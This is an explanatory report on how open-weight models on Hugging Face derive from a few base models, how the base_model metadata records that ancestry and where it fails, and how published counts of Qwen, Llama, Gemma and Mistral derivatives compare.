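# How many open-weight models derive from a few bases, and how well their origins are documented

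## How a model is derived from another and how Hugging Face records it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. These parameters, also called weights, are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware, study it or change it. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of who builds and uses open language models, applies the term to any downloadable weights, whatever their licence and however little their developer discloses. "Open source" is a stricter label, which usually also requires openness about the training data.

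The main place to find open-weight models is the website of the company Hugging Face, often called the Hub. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that it had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, each an entry holding a model's files and documentation. Training a large model from random starting values is expensive, while altering a finished one can be cheap, so many uploaders start from somebody else's weights. The model they start from is the base model, and the result is a derivative. A base model may itself be a derivative. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) reports that 42.8% of the base models in its dataset were fine-tunes of something else. Finding out whether most models derive from a few bases, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the models of the French company Mistral, therefore requires tracing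 chains of ancestors. The evidence for those chains consists largely of notes that uploaders leave.

### Making a new model from an old one

A developer who fine-tunes a model continues training its weights on new data, such as medical dialogues or computer code. Every weight may change, though usually not by much. Bin Adil and Aamir, whose tool compares weights to look for family relations between models, build on an earlier finding that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes the direction of a base model's weights, taken as one long vector. Fine-tuning produces a complete new set of weights with one parent.

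An adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. In the best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the developer freezes a weight matrix W (d × k) and trains two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k). The model then computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, the developer trains about 131,000 numbers and keeps 16.8 million frozen. The repository holds only the small matrices, so anyone running the adapter also needs its one parent model. Some developers instead upload the sum W + BA, which looks like any other fine-tune.

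Merging needs no training. The developer does arithmetic on the weights of two or more existing models, all of which count as parents. The simplest recipe is a weighted average of matching matrices. Another, task arithmetic, starts from a shared base W₀ and adds a share of what each fine-tune changed:

W = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + λ₂(W₂ − W₀)

With both λ's at 0.4, the result is 40% of each fine-tune and 20% of the base. Bin Adil and Aamir argue that every mainstream recipe is exactly or nearly a mixture of this kind. Normally, the parents are fine-tunes of one base and have very similar weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more (1 would mean the same direction). Some hobbyists also stack layers from different models, which makes a network deeper than any of its parents.

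Quantization lowers the precision with which a computer stores each weight, for example from 16 bits to about 4, so the model needs less memory. A quantized copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1 that Bin Adil and Aamir examined takes up 4.4 GB, compared with roughly 15 GB for an uncompressed model of that size. The rounding hardly changes the weights. The copy's weights had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the parent's and 0.003 with those of an unrelated model of the same shape. Many quantized copies circulate in GGUF, a file format for running models on local machines. A developer can also convert a model to another file format without lowering its precision. In both cases, the new repository has one parent.

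Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, sorted the derivations recorded on Hugging Face as of 3 February 2026 into these four types. They counted 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tunes, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges. These are counts of repositories, so an unused adapter counts as much as a widely used fine-tune.

In distillation, a developer collects the answers of a "teacher" model and trains a "student" to reproduce them. The student receives none of the teacher's weights, so comparing the weights of the two cannot reveal the connection. The student may still be a derivative of a third model. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill-Qwen models by fine-tuning Qwen models on text from its own R1, so their weights descend from Qwen, not from R1.

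A developer who reuses an architecture copies only the network's design (the number of layers, the sizes of the matrices and how they connect), not its weights or outputs. OpenLLaMA has the same shapes as Llama, but its developers trained it independently. Bin Adil and Aamir keep it in their reference database as a hard case, because a careless comparison would wrongly suggest that the two models belong to the same family.

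### The base_model tag and the model tree

Hugging Face takes a model's ancestry from its model card, the README file that describes the model on its page. A card can open with a block of structured metadata, in which the uploader can name the parent on an optional `base_model` line. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* gives the example `base_model: HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta`. For a merge, the uploader lists the identifiers of two or more models. People can add metadata through a form on the website, by editing the README, or with Hugging Face's Python library.

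The site's software infers whether each derivative is a finetune, adapter, merge or quantized version, though an uploader can set this label by hand with a second line, `base_model_relation`. The software then adds a searchable tag to the model, beginning for instance with `base_model:finetune:`, and draws the model tree, a browsable graph of parents and derivatives. Since 28 May 2026, visitors have also been able to hide all derivatives and see only original bases, an option announced in Hugging Face's *Filter Models page by Base Models only* (2026). A derivative whose uploader left the `base_model` line blank presumably still appears as an original.

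Four labels do not fit every case. Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B combines a vision encoder from Google with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Wei and colleagues' graph labels it a merge of the two, although two such different networks cannot be averaged. A change of format has no label of its own. The card for ggerganov's *bert-base-uncased*, a converted copy of a Google model, contains only a `base_model` entry and a link to the conversion code. The relation field is also messier in practice than the documentation suggests. The dataset that accompanies *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025), by Horwitz and colleagues, has eleven different values in its relation column.

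Software fills in part of the record too. According to Hugging Face, many libraries add metadata automatically when a user uploads a model, and some also write the card's text. The card of parnia-h's *SmolVLM-Base-custom* lists HuggingFaceTB/SmolVLM-Base as the parent, but it calls the model a "fine-tuned version" although the repository holds an adapter. It also gives the training data as "the None dataset" and has "More information needed" under the description and the intended uses. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically" in the cards of about 30% of derivatives. An adapter's configuration file often contains the parent's name too, and Wei and colleagues used it when a model had no tag.

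Hugging Face describes no check that the declared parent is the true one, though it says the web form ensures that a model's task is valid. Bin Adil and Aamir call the `base_model` field "optional, unverified, and frequently absent".

If an uploader doesn't name the parent model, the entry is added later, if at all. Librarian Bot, an automated account, searches README files for the parent's name and proposes the missing `base_model` line to the owner. Hugging Face also asked volunteers to do this by hand in its *base_model_sprint*, and told them that a missing entry was better than an incorrect one. Its staff sometimes asked uploaders directly. In *Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, julien-c asked for the line on one repository, and the uploader bartowski, who publishes GGUF copies of other people's models, promised to include it "from now on".

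### An example: the Granite 3.1 tree

Laufer and colleagues, who assembled a dataset of 1.86 million models, describe in detail one family derived from Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. The family has 147 models, including Granite 3.1 itself, and spans five generations.

Granite 3.1 has 18 direct children, of which 5 are fine-tunes and 13 are quantizations. Only two of these children, both fine-tunes, have recorded children, and one has many more than the other. The remaining 128 models in the tree therefore all descend from those two fine-tunes. This is roughly what one would expect, since people make quantized copies mainly to run them, and Laufer and colleagues find that quantizations and adapters are far less likely than fine-tunes to have derivatives.

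The family tree depends on a few lines of metadata. If the uploader of the busier fine-tune had left `base_model` blank, that fine-tune and everything below it would have dropped out of IBM's family and formed a separate tree, with a model IBM didn't make at its root. The count of IBM's direct children would have fallen by only one.

The same method separates models that most people would call relatives. Developers usually publish the different sizes of one release as separate base models, so Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B each head a family in Laufer and colleagues' data. This is often right if descent means inheriting weights, because a developer may well have trained each size from scratch. But anyone counting all the models that descend from "Qwen" has to add these families together.

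### How the record can fail

The most common gap is a missing tag. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a `base_model` tag on 568,496 of 1,922,385 models, or 29.6%. The other 70.4% include both original models and undeclared derivatives, which can't be distinguished by the missing tag alone. A missing tag doesn't necessarily mean that anyone hid the parent, since the model card's text may still name it. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) took 2,055 test cases with known parents and extracted the model names from each card's text, excluding the metadata block. The correct base was among those names in 54.3% of cases, and it was almost always the first one mentioned. When the card's text doesn't identify the parent either, researchers can sometimes determine it from the model's weights.

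Some tags lead to an intermediate copy instead of the original. Unsloth, a community account, republishes other developers' models as quantized builds ready for fine-tuning, and people who fine-tune those builds may well list Unsloth's copy as the parent. In a 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, Unsloth is the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, although many of its builds belong to the Qwen family. Such a tag is accurate, and the volunteers in Hugging Face's sprint had instructions to prefer the most direct ancestor. It misleads only readers who don't go on to check the copy's own tag, but if the copy has no tag, they can't use tags to trace the model any further.

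Other tags are wrong. Wei and colleagues had to remove self-loops, in which a model was listed as its own parent. A program can easily find these, but it can't easily find a plausible but false parent, because nothing in the metadata contradicts it. There is little evidence on how often models list a false parent. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one missing or incorrect critical metadata field, but that figure combines missing and incorrect fields and is not specific to parentage.

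A tag can also outlast the model it refers to, because it contains only an identifier. If the owner deletes the parent's repository, the children may keep the tag, but nobody can open the parent's card or look up the grandparent, even if every uploader filled in the field correctly.

Finally, the parent may not be on Hugging Face. The field takes Hub identifiers, and a company that fine-tunes an unreleased in-house model has none to enter. Neither does a developer whose base is available only on another site, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. Without an identifier, both derivatives look like original models on Hugging Face.

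### What a download is

Hugging Face also publishes download counts, and researchers often use them to judge which models matter. A model can consist of many files, so counting every file would inflate the total. According to its *Models Download Stats*, Hugging Face instead counts HTTP requests for certain "query files", by default small configuration files such as `config.json`. Each request counts as one download, whether it is a GET request, which fetches the file, or a HEAD request, which retrieves only information about it.

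Under this rule, every GGUF file counts separately, so a person who copies a whole repository of GGUF versions registers several downloads. A repository without a recognised query file can show none, as users explain in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* states that the figures "are not deduplicated by user", so repeated requests by one person are not merged. For datasets, by contrast, Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* describes a rule that counts all of a user's requests within five minutes once. All-time totals can also fall. A user reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) that the figure for Qwen3.5-4B fell from 19.7 million to 18.0 million between 8 and 13 June 2026, and Hugging Face replied that this was a known issue.

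None of this measures deployment, meaning the use of a model to do work for somebody. Lambert and Brand point out that a company can download a model once and serve any number of customers from its own copy without contacting Hugging Face again. Downloads can also overstate use, because automated tests and bots fetch small models repeatedly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automatic tests download OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses. Counts of served tokens, the units of text that a model processes for its users, come closer to measuring actual use. Lambert and Brand include such counts from OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many models, but only for the ten most-used open models each month.

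Longpre and colleagues cleaned the download data by counting at most one download per user per day and, for many of their results, leaving out downloads of models more than a year old. They also had to decide whether to count downloads of a derived model toward its base. A download of a Llama fine-tune counts toward the fine-tune and not Llama unless researchers reassign it, which requires knowing the fine-tune's parent. Hugging Face's metadata often lacked the details they needed, so they had trained annotators collect the derivations by hand for 2,875 of the most-downloaded models.

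## A census of 1.86 million models and their family trees

Laufer and colleagues published their census of Hugging Face in August 2025. It covers 1.86 million models, about two thirds as many as the Hub had a year later, and was the largest dataset of its kind at the time. They studied how models descend from one another and which recorded traits change between parent and child.

Earlier maps were smaller or had a different purpose. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023) linked 128 models, 64 datasets and 70 applications through 356 dependencies, and included closed products such as GitHub Copilot. According to Stanford HAI's introduction to the project, one use was to find out which products would suffer if the OpenAI API went down. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025) drew on 760,460 models gathered from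 Hugging Face in July 2024. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) mapped 402,654 models and datasets on the site on 30 June 2025.

### Collecting the models and their links

Laufer and colleagues first queried Hugging Face's API, the interface through which programs read the site, for lists of up to 1,000 models at a time until they had every public model. This gave them a metadata record for each model, with its identifier, creation date, task, downloads, likes and tags. They then requested the model cards one by one.

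The links in the census come from the models' `base_model` tags and cover fine-tunes, adapters, quantizations and merges. Rahman and colleagues also searched the text of model cards for phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2".

Most of the analysis of family resemblance uses only fine-tuning links. Without merges, every model has at most one parent, which keeps the graph a tree. Adapters and quantizations rarely have children, so they add little to a study of several generations. To measure the depth of whole families, Laufer and colleagues kept the merges but followed only the first parent listed for each model.

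Declared links can be ambiguous. In a graph with about 127,000 links, Stalnaker and colleagues found 16,477 cases in which an uploader gave a base model's name but not its owner. "roberta-base" usually means Facebook AI's model, but 39 other models had the same name. Stalnaker and colleagues assumed that the uploader meant the most popular model with that name. Another 2,501 declarations matched no model they could find.

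### How many models have a recorded parent

Laufer and colleagues' figures help to estimate the share of models with a recorded parent, which they don't report directly. They counted 191,072 fine-tuning links. Since each fine-tune has one parent, recorded fine-tunes make up 10.3% of the 1,862,846 models. The paper has no matching counts for adapters, quantizations and merges. Its licence analysis uses 320,065 "inheritances", or pairs of parent and child, which is too many to be fine-tunes alone. If every pair had a different child, those children would make up 17.2% of all models.

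The true share is probably higher, because the licence analysis seems to omit pairs in which either model has no stated licence. Its ranking of licences has no entry for "none", although only 37.8% of the models that Stalnaker and colleagues collected declared a licence in their metadata. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* counted tags directly and found 29.6%.

The mix of derivative types supports the same conclusion. Fine-tunes made up 37% of the derivatives that Wei and colleagues counted in February 2026. If the proportion was the same in the census, its 191,072 fine-tunes imply a total of about 512,000 derivatives, or 27.5% of its models. Hugging Face's *Base model explorer*, an undated search tool, has parent information for an even larger share but covers only part of the Hub.

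| Source | Models covered | Share with a recorded parent |
|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker and colleagues, July 2024 | 760,460 | 15.4% |
| Rahman and colleagues, June 2025 | about 1.8 million | about 17% |
| Laufer and colleagues, fine-tunes only | 1,862,846 | 10.3% |
| Laufer and colleagues, pairs in the licence analysis | 1,862,846 | at most 17.2% |
| *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* | 1,922,385 | 29.6% |
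| Hugging Face, *Base model explorer*, undated | 888,983 | 37.6% |

The 17% for Rahman and colleagues comes from the 305,636 derivatives in their graph and is probably too low as well. They count 40% fewer fine-tunes than the census, although the Hub was almost the same size. In their ranking of the datasets that trained the most models, the number 300 appears five times, which looks like a limit on how many entries their software retrieved. The first two entries in that ranking, "Mistral-v0.1" and "TinyLlama-1.1B-v1.0", are names of models, not datasets. They also write that only 2.79% of models provide a model tree, which is hard to reconcile with their own graph.

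All these shares reflect only recorded origins, so the true share of derivatives must be higher. Stalnaker and colleagues examined the 187 models that ranked among the top 100 by downloads or by likes. Eight were quantized copies, which must have had a parent, but none named it in the `base_model` field.

### Broad trees and a few long chains

In the census, 79% of recorded fine-tunes start directly from a model at the root of their tree, 16% are one generation further down, and 6% are deeper. It has 40,922 fine-tunes with a recorded grandparent and 10,965 with a great-grandparent. These figures understate the depth a little because this part of the analysis ignores quantization links, so a fine-tune of a quantized copy counts as first-generation.

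The trees are also very wide. Laufer and colleagues counted 119.8 million pairs of siblings, meaning two fine-tunes of the same parent. The 191,072 fine-tunes therefore have about 1,250 siblings each on average, which is possible only if some parents have thousands of children. Counting all types of derivative, the model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs. A year earlier, in Stalnaker and colleagues' data, it was DistilBERT, a small text model with 5,240 children. Only 1.8% of the models in that earlier graph had any children, and 150 had a hundred or more.

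Laufer and colleagues measured the shape of whole trees by their structural virality, the average number of links between two members of a tree. A parent with 100 children and no grandchildren scores just under 2, because almost every pair is connected through the parent. A single chain of 101 models scores 34. Many trees in the census had low scores, so they are closer to one parent with many direct children than to a long chain. The ten largest trees grew slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again.

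Some lineages nevertheless reach nearly 40 generations, but a single developer can own most of the models in a chain. In one chain that Stalnaker and colleagues traced, 39 models belonged to the owner of the last one. The deepest lineage in Rahman and colleagues' graph leads to *command-r-1-layer*, which has 39 levels of fine-tunes above it. Several others in their top ten lead from *clinical_180K* to *clinical_259k*, *clinical_260k* and *clinical_300k*, which, judging by their names, are successive saves from one project. In more than 80% of the chains in Stalnaker and colleagues' data, though, the owner of the last model owned none of the others.

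Merges can join separate trees, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that if merges become common enough, nearly all models could end up in one connected group. In Stalnaker and colleagues' graph of models alone, the largest group had 28,879 members, or 3.8% of the total. Rahman and colleagues found a group with 61.4% of everything in their graph, but that graph also includes datasets, which connect models with no common ancestor.

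### Family resemblance in the metadata

Laufer and colleagues borrow from genetics, treating a model's metadata as its DNA, and test whether related models have similar metadata. Their main measure is the cosine similarity of TF-IDF vectors, a standard way to compare texts.

The method starts with a list of the most frequent terms, either single words or pairs of adjacent words, in all the records. Each record becomes a list of numbers, one for every term:

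value = (times the term appears in the record) ÷ (share of all records that contain the term)

The division gives rare terms more weight. Two models that both have a common tag such as "text-generation" gain little similarity from it, while a shared unusual tag counts for much more. The similarity of two records u and v is then

(u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top part multiplies the two values for each term and adds up the products. The bottom part multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, so that long records don't score higher just for being long. The score is 0 if the records have no terms in common and 1 if they have the same terms in the same proportions.

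Here is an invented example with a parent and two fine-tunes, one for medical and one for legal text.

| Term | Share of records with it | Parent | Medical child | Legal child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-generation | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| gemma licence | 1/5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| apache-2.0 licence | 1/4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| medical | 1/5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| legal | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The parent and the medical child have only "text-generation" in common, so their similarity is 4 / (√29 × √45), or about 0.11. The two children share both "text-generation" and a licence, so their similarity is (4 + 16) / 45, or about 0.44. The children are more similar to each other than to the parent because both changed in the same way.

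In the real data, Laufer and colleagues likewise found that members of one family had much more similar metadata than random pairs of models, and that similarity fell as the number of generations between two models grew. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If children inherited their parent's traits and then changed at random, they should resemble their parent more. Laufer and colleagues conclude that fine-tunes of one parent tend to depart from it in similar ways. They saw the same general pattern with two other measures and with the text of model cards.

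The measure compares descriptions, not weights. Comparing weights could easily give the reverse order. If two developers fine-tune the same model, and each moves its weights a distance d in a direction unrelated to the other's, each child is d from the parent but √2 × d, or about 1.4d, from the other child. The sibling result is therefore weak evidence about whether two fine-tunes behave alike.

Part of the result may also come from how Hugging Face writes its metadata. Two siblings share a `base_model:finetune:` tag, which names their parent and is missing from the parent's own record. Laufer and colleagues don't describe removing this tag before the comparison. Software also adds the same tags and text to many fine-tunes, whatever their developers did to the model. These effects would make siblings look more alike even if the developers' choices had no common direction.

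Very large families dominate the averages too. A parent with 500 children contributes 124,750 sibling pairs, while a parent with two children contributes one. Laufer and colleagues sampled randomly from all such pairs, so each parent is represented in proportion to its number of pairs. Their counts imply that the average sibling pair has a parent with about 4,800 recorded fine-tunes. The finding may not hold for the many small families.

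### Model cards get shorter

About 67% of the models in the census have a model card. The median card has 2,073 characters, but a few very long cards raise the mean to 3,576. Lengths range from 11 characters to more than 18 million.

Models with recorded relatives almost always have a model card, but other models often lack one. This is partly because uploaders normally declare a model's parent in the metadata at the top of its card, so a derivative without a card tends to appear to have no relatives.

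Within families, a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. Laufer and colleagues describe this as a thinning of documentation over the generations. The two figures suggest averages of about 10,000 characters for parents and 5,000 for children, so even the children's cards are longer than the Hub average. Part of the gap presumably arises because models that attract many derivatives tend to have unusually thorough cards. A developer who uploads a quantized copy also has little reason to repeat everything in the original's card, as long as there is a working link to it.

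About 30% of derivatives' cards contain automatically generated text, which is a clearer sign that uploaders put less effort into them. Laufer and colleagues found the phrases that identify this text only in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters, and infer that merging and quantizing tools don't generate it.

Original models can also be poorly documented. Stalnaker and colleagues found that the card of OpenAI's *clip-vit-large-patch14-336*, which had 5.8 million downloads, contained little besides basic training settings and software versions. Hugging Face's staff had written the cards for two Microsoft models because the developers hadn't.

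### Licences become more permissive

In 14.98% of the 320,065 inheritances, or about 48,000, the child has a different licence from its parent. To see whether these changes tended to go in one direction, Laufer and colleagues compared each pair of the 20 most common licences. If more models changed from licence A to licence B than from B to A, they drew an arrow from A to B. They then searched for the order of licences that agreed with as many arrows as possible.

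The best order agrees with 132 of the 140 arrows and with 84% of all individual changes. If the changes had no direction, no order could agree with much more than half. Google's Gemma licence, several of Meta's Llama licences and two OpenRAIL licences come near the beginning, and all of them restrict how people may use a model. Apache-2.0 and most of the Creative Commons licences that allow commercial use come later. For instance, models under the Gemma licence most often have children under Apache-2.0 or MIT, which have none of Gemma's restrictions on use.

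The order doesn't run consistently from strict to permissive. MIT, one of the most permissive licences, comes ninth, before Llama 3.3's licence and a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. Many licence changes also go in the opposite direction. The most common change in Stalnaker and colleagues' data was from the non-commercial licence CC-BY-NC-4.0 to Apache-2.0 (11,001 cases), but the second most common was the reverse (7,427).

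Stalnaker and colleagues found different licences in 24% of their parent-child pairs, a higher share than in the census. Their figure includes 19,435 pairs in which only the parent had a licence and 10,548 in which only the child did. Without these, the share falls to 13.3%, close to the census figure. But their 274,104 pairs are more than twice the number of links in their graph. They seem to have counted pairs along each lineage, so a link would count once for each lineage it belongs to.

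Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Stalnaker and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that uploaders may choose licences they already know from writing software. The metadata can't show which is right. In their conference abstract, Laufer and colleagues describe the licence changes as "often in violation" of the parent's terms. That is plausible for a Gemma derivative under MIT, but they compared licence tags and didn't examine individual cases. Whether a changed licence has any legal effect is a separate question.

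Listed languages and tasks change too. Parents often list many languages, while their fine-tunes tend to list one or a few, usually including English. These lists record only what uploaders wrote, so a multilingual model may still handle French after someone fine-tunes it on English text and lists only English. The stated task differs between parent and child in 23% of cases. Of these changes, 95% fit a single order, from basic text processing, such as filling in missing words, through translation and text generation to classification and reinforcement learning. Laufer and colleagues hypothesize that this order mirrors the stages in which developers build models.

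### Relatives without a link

Laufer and colleagues say that relying on declared links limits their work. They propose that later studies use configuration files and model weights. Other researchers have since used these to fill in missing parent models.

Hugging Face began to store creation dates in March 2022 and gave all existing models the same date. Laufer and colleagues warn that this could make older models look more alike than they are. A census also goes out of date quickly. Rahman and colleagues counted about 3,843 new models and 779 deletions a day between 25 June and 15 July 2025.

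Laufer and colleagues count different sizes of one release, such as the Qwen1.5 models, as separate families, which they also list as a limitation. Researchers who want to combine these families can't rely on names alone. Of the 3,335 models under the Llama 3 licence in Stalnaker and colleagues' data, 27% didn't have "llama" in their name.

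## How many models descend from Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral

The census gives no total for Qwen as a whole because it treats each size of a release as a separate family. Hugging Face's reports do give one, since they group derivatives by the organisation behind the base model. During 2026, Hugging Face and Alibaba published totals for Qwen ranging from 113,000 to more than 300,000. The totals differ partly because Qwen grew over the year and partly because they cover different things.

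### Five totals for Qwen

*State of Open Source on Hugging Face: Spring 2026* (Hugging Face, 2026), published on 17 March, counts more than 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, and more than 200,000 when it includes "all models that tag Qwen". It doesn't define either group. The smaller count presumably covers models whose `base_model` tag names one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and the larger seems to cover any model with Qwen somewhere in its tags.

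Hugging Face's software also tags models by architecture, for example as `qwen2`, so a fine-tune can have a Qwen tag even if its uploader never named a parent. But a model trained from scratch with Qwen's architecture would have the same tag, so the roughly 87,000 extra models are only probable relatives of Qwen.

In August, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of "Qwen-based models" in a report quoted by Constellation Research. Its next report, published on 30 November, gave a figure of more than 170,000, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

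Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, twice the figure in Hugging Face's August report. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, attributes the claim to an emailed statement from the company and gives no method for it. The statement appeared within a day of Hugging Face's report, so growth can't explain the difference.

Alibaba's count of 300,000 derivatives may include models on websites other than Hugging Face. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model, by a smaller margin* compares the two figures and notes that Alibaba runs its own distribution platform, ModelScope. CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, contrasts the 300,000 with the number "on Hugging Face alone". eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* says that Alibaba's download total covers several platforms, and its derivative count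 could too.

If Alibaba used Hugging Face's August definition, other sites would need to hold about 149,000 Qwen derivatives for its claim to be true, almost as many as Hugging Face does. If it counted every model tagged Qwen, they would need to hold 100,000 or fewer. Developers can also upload the same model to two sites, and Alibaba doesn't say whether it removed such duplicates. The claim could be true, but it isn't comparable with the totals for Google or Meta, which cover only Hugging Face.

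| Published in 2026 | Source | Qwen derivatives | What the figure seems to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March | Hugging Face | over 113,000 | models that name a Qwen model as their base |
| 17 March | Hugging Face | over 200,000 | all models tagged Qwen |
| August | Hugging Face, quoted by Constellation Research | 151,448 | models on Hugging Face that name a Qwen model as their base |
| August | Alibaba, quoted by Rai | over 300,000 | unstated, possibly several platforms |
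| 30 November | Hugging Face, summarised by 凤凰网 | over 170,000 | probably the same as in August |

### Children, descendants and copies

Even with perfect records, the size of a model family depends on which descendants are counted. Suppose a base model has 10 fine-tunes, and one of those has 4 fine-tunes of its own and 5 GGUF copies made by hobbyists. The base then has 10 direct children and 19 descendants, or 14 without the GGUF copies. A company that wants a large number can choose 19, while a researcher measuring how often developers picked this base for a new project might prefer 10.

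Hugging Face's totals for Qwen probably correspond to the 10. The best evidence is Hugging Face's *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated table of the 20 organisations with the most derivatives. Its total for Qwen, 134,553, falls between Hugging Face's totals for March and August. The table lists only 25,655 quantized models for all 20 organisations, whereas Wei and colleagues found 124,908 on the whole site in early February. If the table included all descendants, these organisations should account for most of the site's quantized models. The low number makes sense if the table counts only direct derivatives and most quantized models are copies of community fine-tunes, which makes them grandchildren or more distant descendants of the base.

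The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, also supports this reading. It gives 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, about three times the 9,564 quantized Qwen derivatives in the table. A few months of ordinary growth wouldn't explain so large a difference, so the GGUF figure probably includes copies of other people's Qwen fine-tunes. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some uploaders may also have labelled their quantized copies as something else.

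If the totals count only direct children, Qwen's full number of descendants on Hugging Face is higher than any of them. In the census, about a fifth of recorded fine-tunes were at least two generations from the root of their tree.

### Growth during 2026

According to Hugging Face's August report, developers added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026. Readers can check this rate against the published totals.

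The total rose by about 38,400 in the 150 days between the reports of 17 March and 14 August, or 256 a day, which is well above the reported range. Deletions can't explain the difference, because they would make the total grow by less than the number of uploads. Adding a missing `base_model` tag to an old model would raise the total without creating a new repository, but there is no sign that this happened on such a scale.

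The March report more likely used older data. At 180 to 210 new models a day, Qwen's total would have taken between 183 and 214 days to grow from 113,000 to 151,448. Counting back from the end of July, the total would have been 113,000 sometime between the end of December 2025 and the end of January 2026. That would fit the March report, which mostly describes 2025.

The increase after August is closer to the reported rate. The number of derivatives rose by 18,552 in 108 days, from 151,448 to 170,000, or about 172 a day. The November figure is "more than" 170,000, so the true rate was probably a little higher. A total of 171,000, for example, would mean 181 a day.

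The rest of Hugging Face grew quickly too. The number of public models rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese summary of the August report. This is a net gain of about 2,500 a day, so new Qwen derivatives amounted to 7% or 8% of it. 凤凰网 reports that by the end of November the site had more than 3 million models, as well as 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces (small web applications).

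AI agents created some of these repositories. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories of any kind. An agent can upload many versions of a model during one project, so a rising number of derivatives doesn't necessarily mean that more developers have chosen the base.

### Google, Meta and Mistral

Google came second in August with 82,506 derivatives. Hugging Face gave Meta's numbers only as ratios. Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models and 4.7 times as many as Llama. This implies about 58,000 derivatives for Meta, including about 32,000 for Llama. Because the ratios are rounded, Meta's total could be between 57,200 and 59,400, and Llama's between 31,900 and 32,600.

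Hugging Face wrote in March that Alibaba had more derivatives than Google and Meta combined. This was also true in the August figures, though by only about 11,000.

The August report's figure for Google, 82,506, includes derivatives of many older Google models that people still fine-tune, such as Flan-T5 for text and ViT for images. It is therefore an upper limit for direct derivatives of Gemma. In the undated table, Google's row covers 350 base models. Meta has two rows, one for "meta" with 72 base models and one for "facebook", its older research account, with 404.

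The table is also the most recent source with an exact number for Mistral, which ranks ninth with 13,554 derivatives, about a tenth of Qwen's total.

| Organisation | Base models | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Quantized | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 271 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 | 1,761 | 134,553 |
| Google | 350 | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 | 218 | 74,703 |
| Meta | 72 | 13,225 | 21,056 | 3,597 | 940 | 38,818 |
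| Facebook | 404 | 1,624 | 12,056 | 431 | 5 | 14,116 |
| Mistral | 55 | 5,974 | 4,388 | 2,116 | 1,076 | 13,554 |

Most of Qwen's lead comes from adapters, which make up 70% of its derivatives. Without them, Qwen would have 40,233 derivatives, only slightly more than Meta's two accounts together (38,085) and Google (35,838). If one counts only fine-tunes, the order of the three largest developers is reversed, with 33,112 for Meta's two accounts, 32,433 for Google and 28,908 for Qwen. This is partly because developers have had many more years to fine-tune Google's and Facebook's older models.

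Adapters make up an even larger share, 97%, of the derivatives of models from Black Forest Labs, the developer of the image generator FLUX.1-dev. Its 17 base models have 38,823 derivatives, five more than the "meta" row.

The table's column for merges contains only zeros, although Wei and colleagues found 14,455 merges on the site. Some may be in the "Other" column, which holds 8% of Mistral's derivatives and about 1% of Qwen's. Others have only community fine-tunes as parents, so they wouldn't appear as direct children of any large developer's model. A merge can also have parents from two developers, and the table has no explanation of which one it is counted under.

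Grouping by developer can also hide ancestry. DeepSeek has 7,439 derivatives in the table, and some may be fine-tunes of its R1-Distill-Qwen models, whose weights come from Qwen. Even a correctly tagged fine-tune of one of these models counts toward DeepSeek's total, not Qwen's.

### Unsloth and other repackagers

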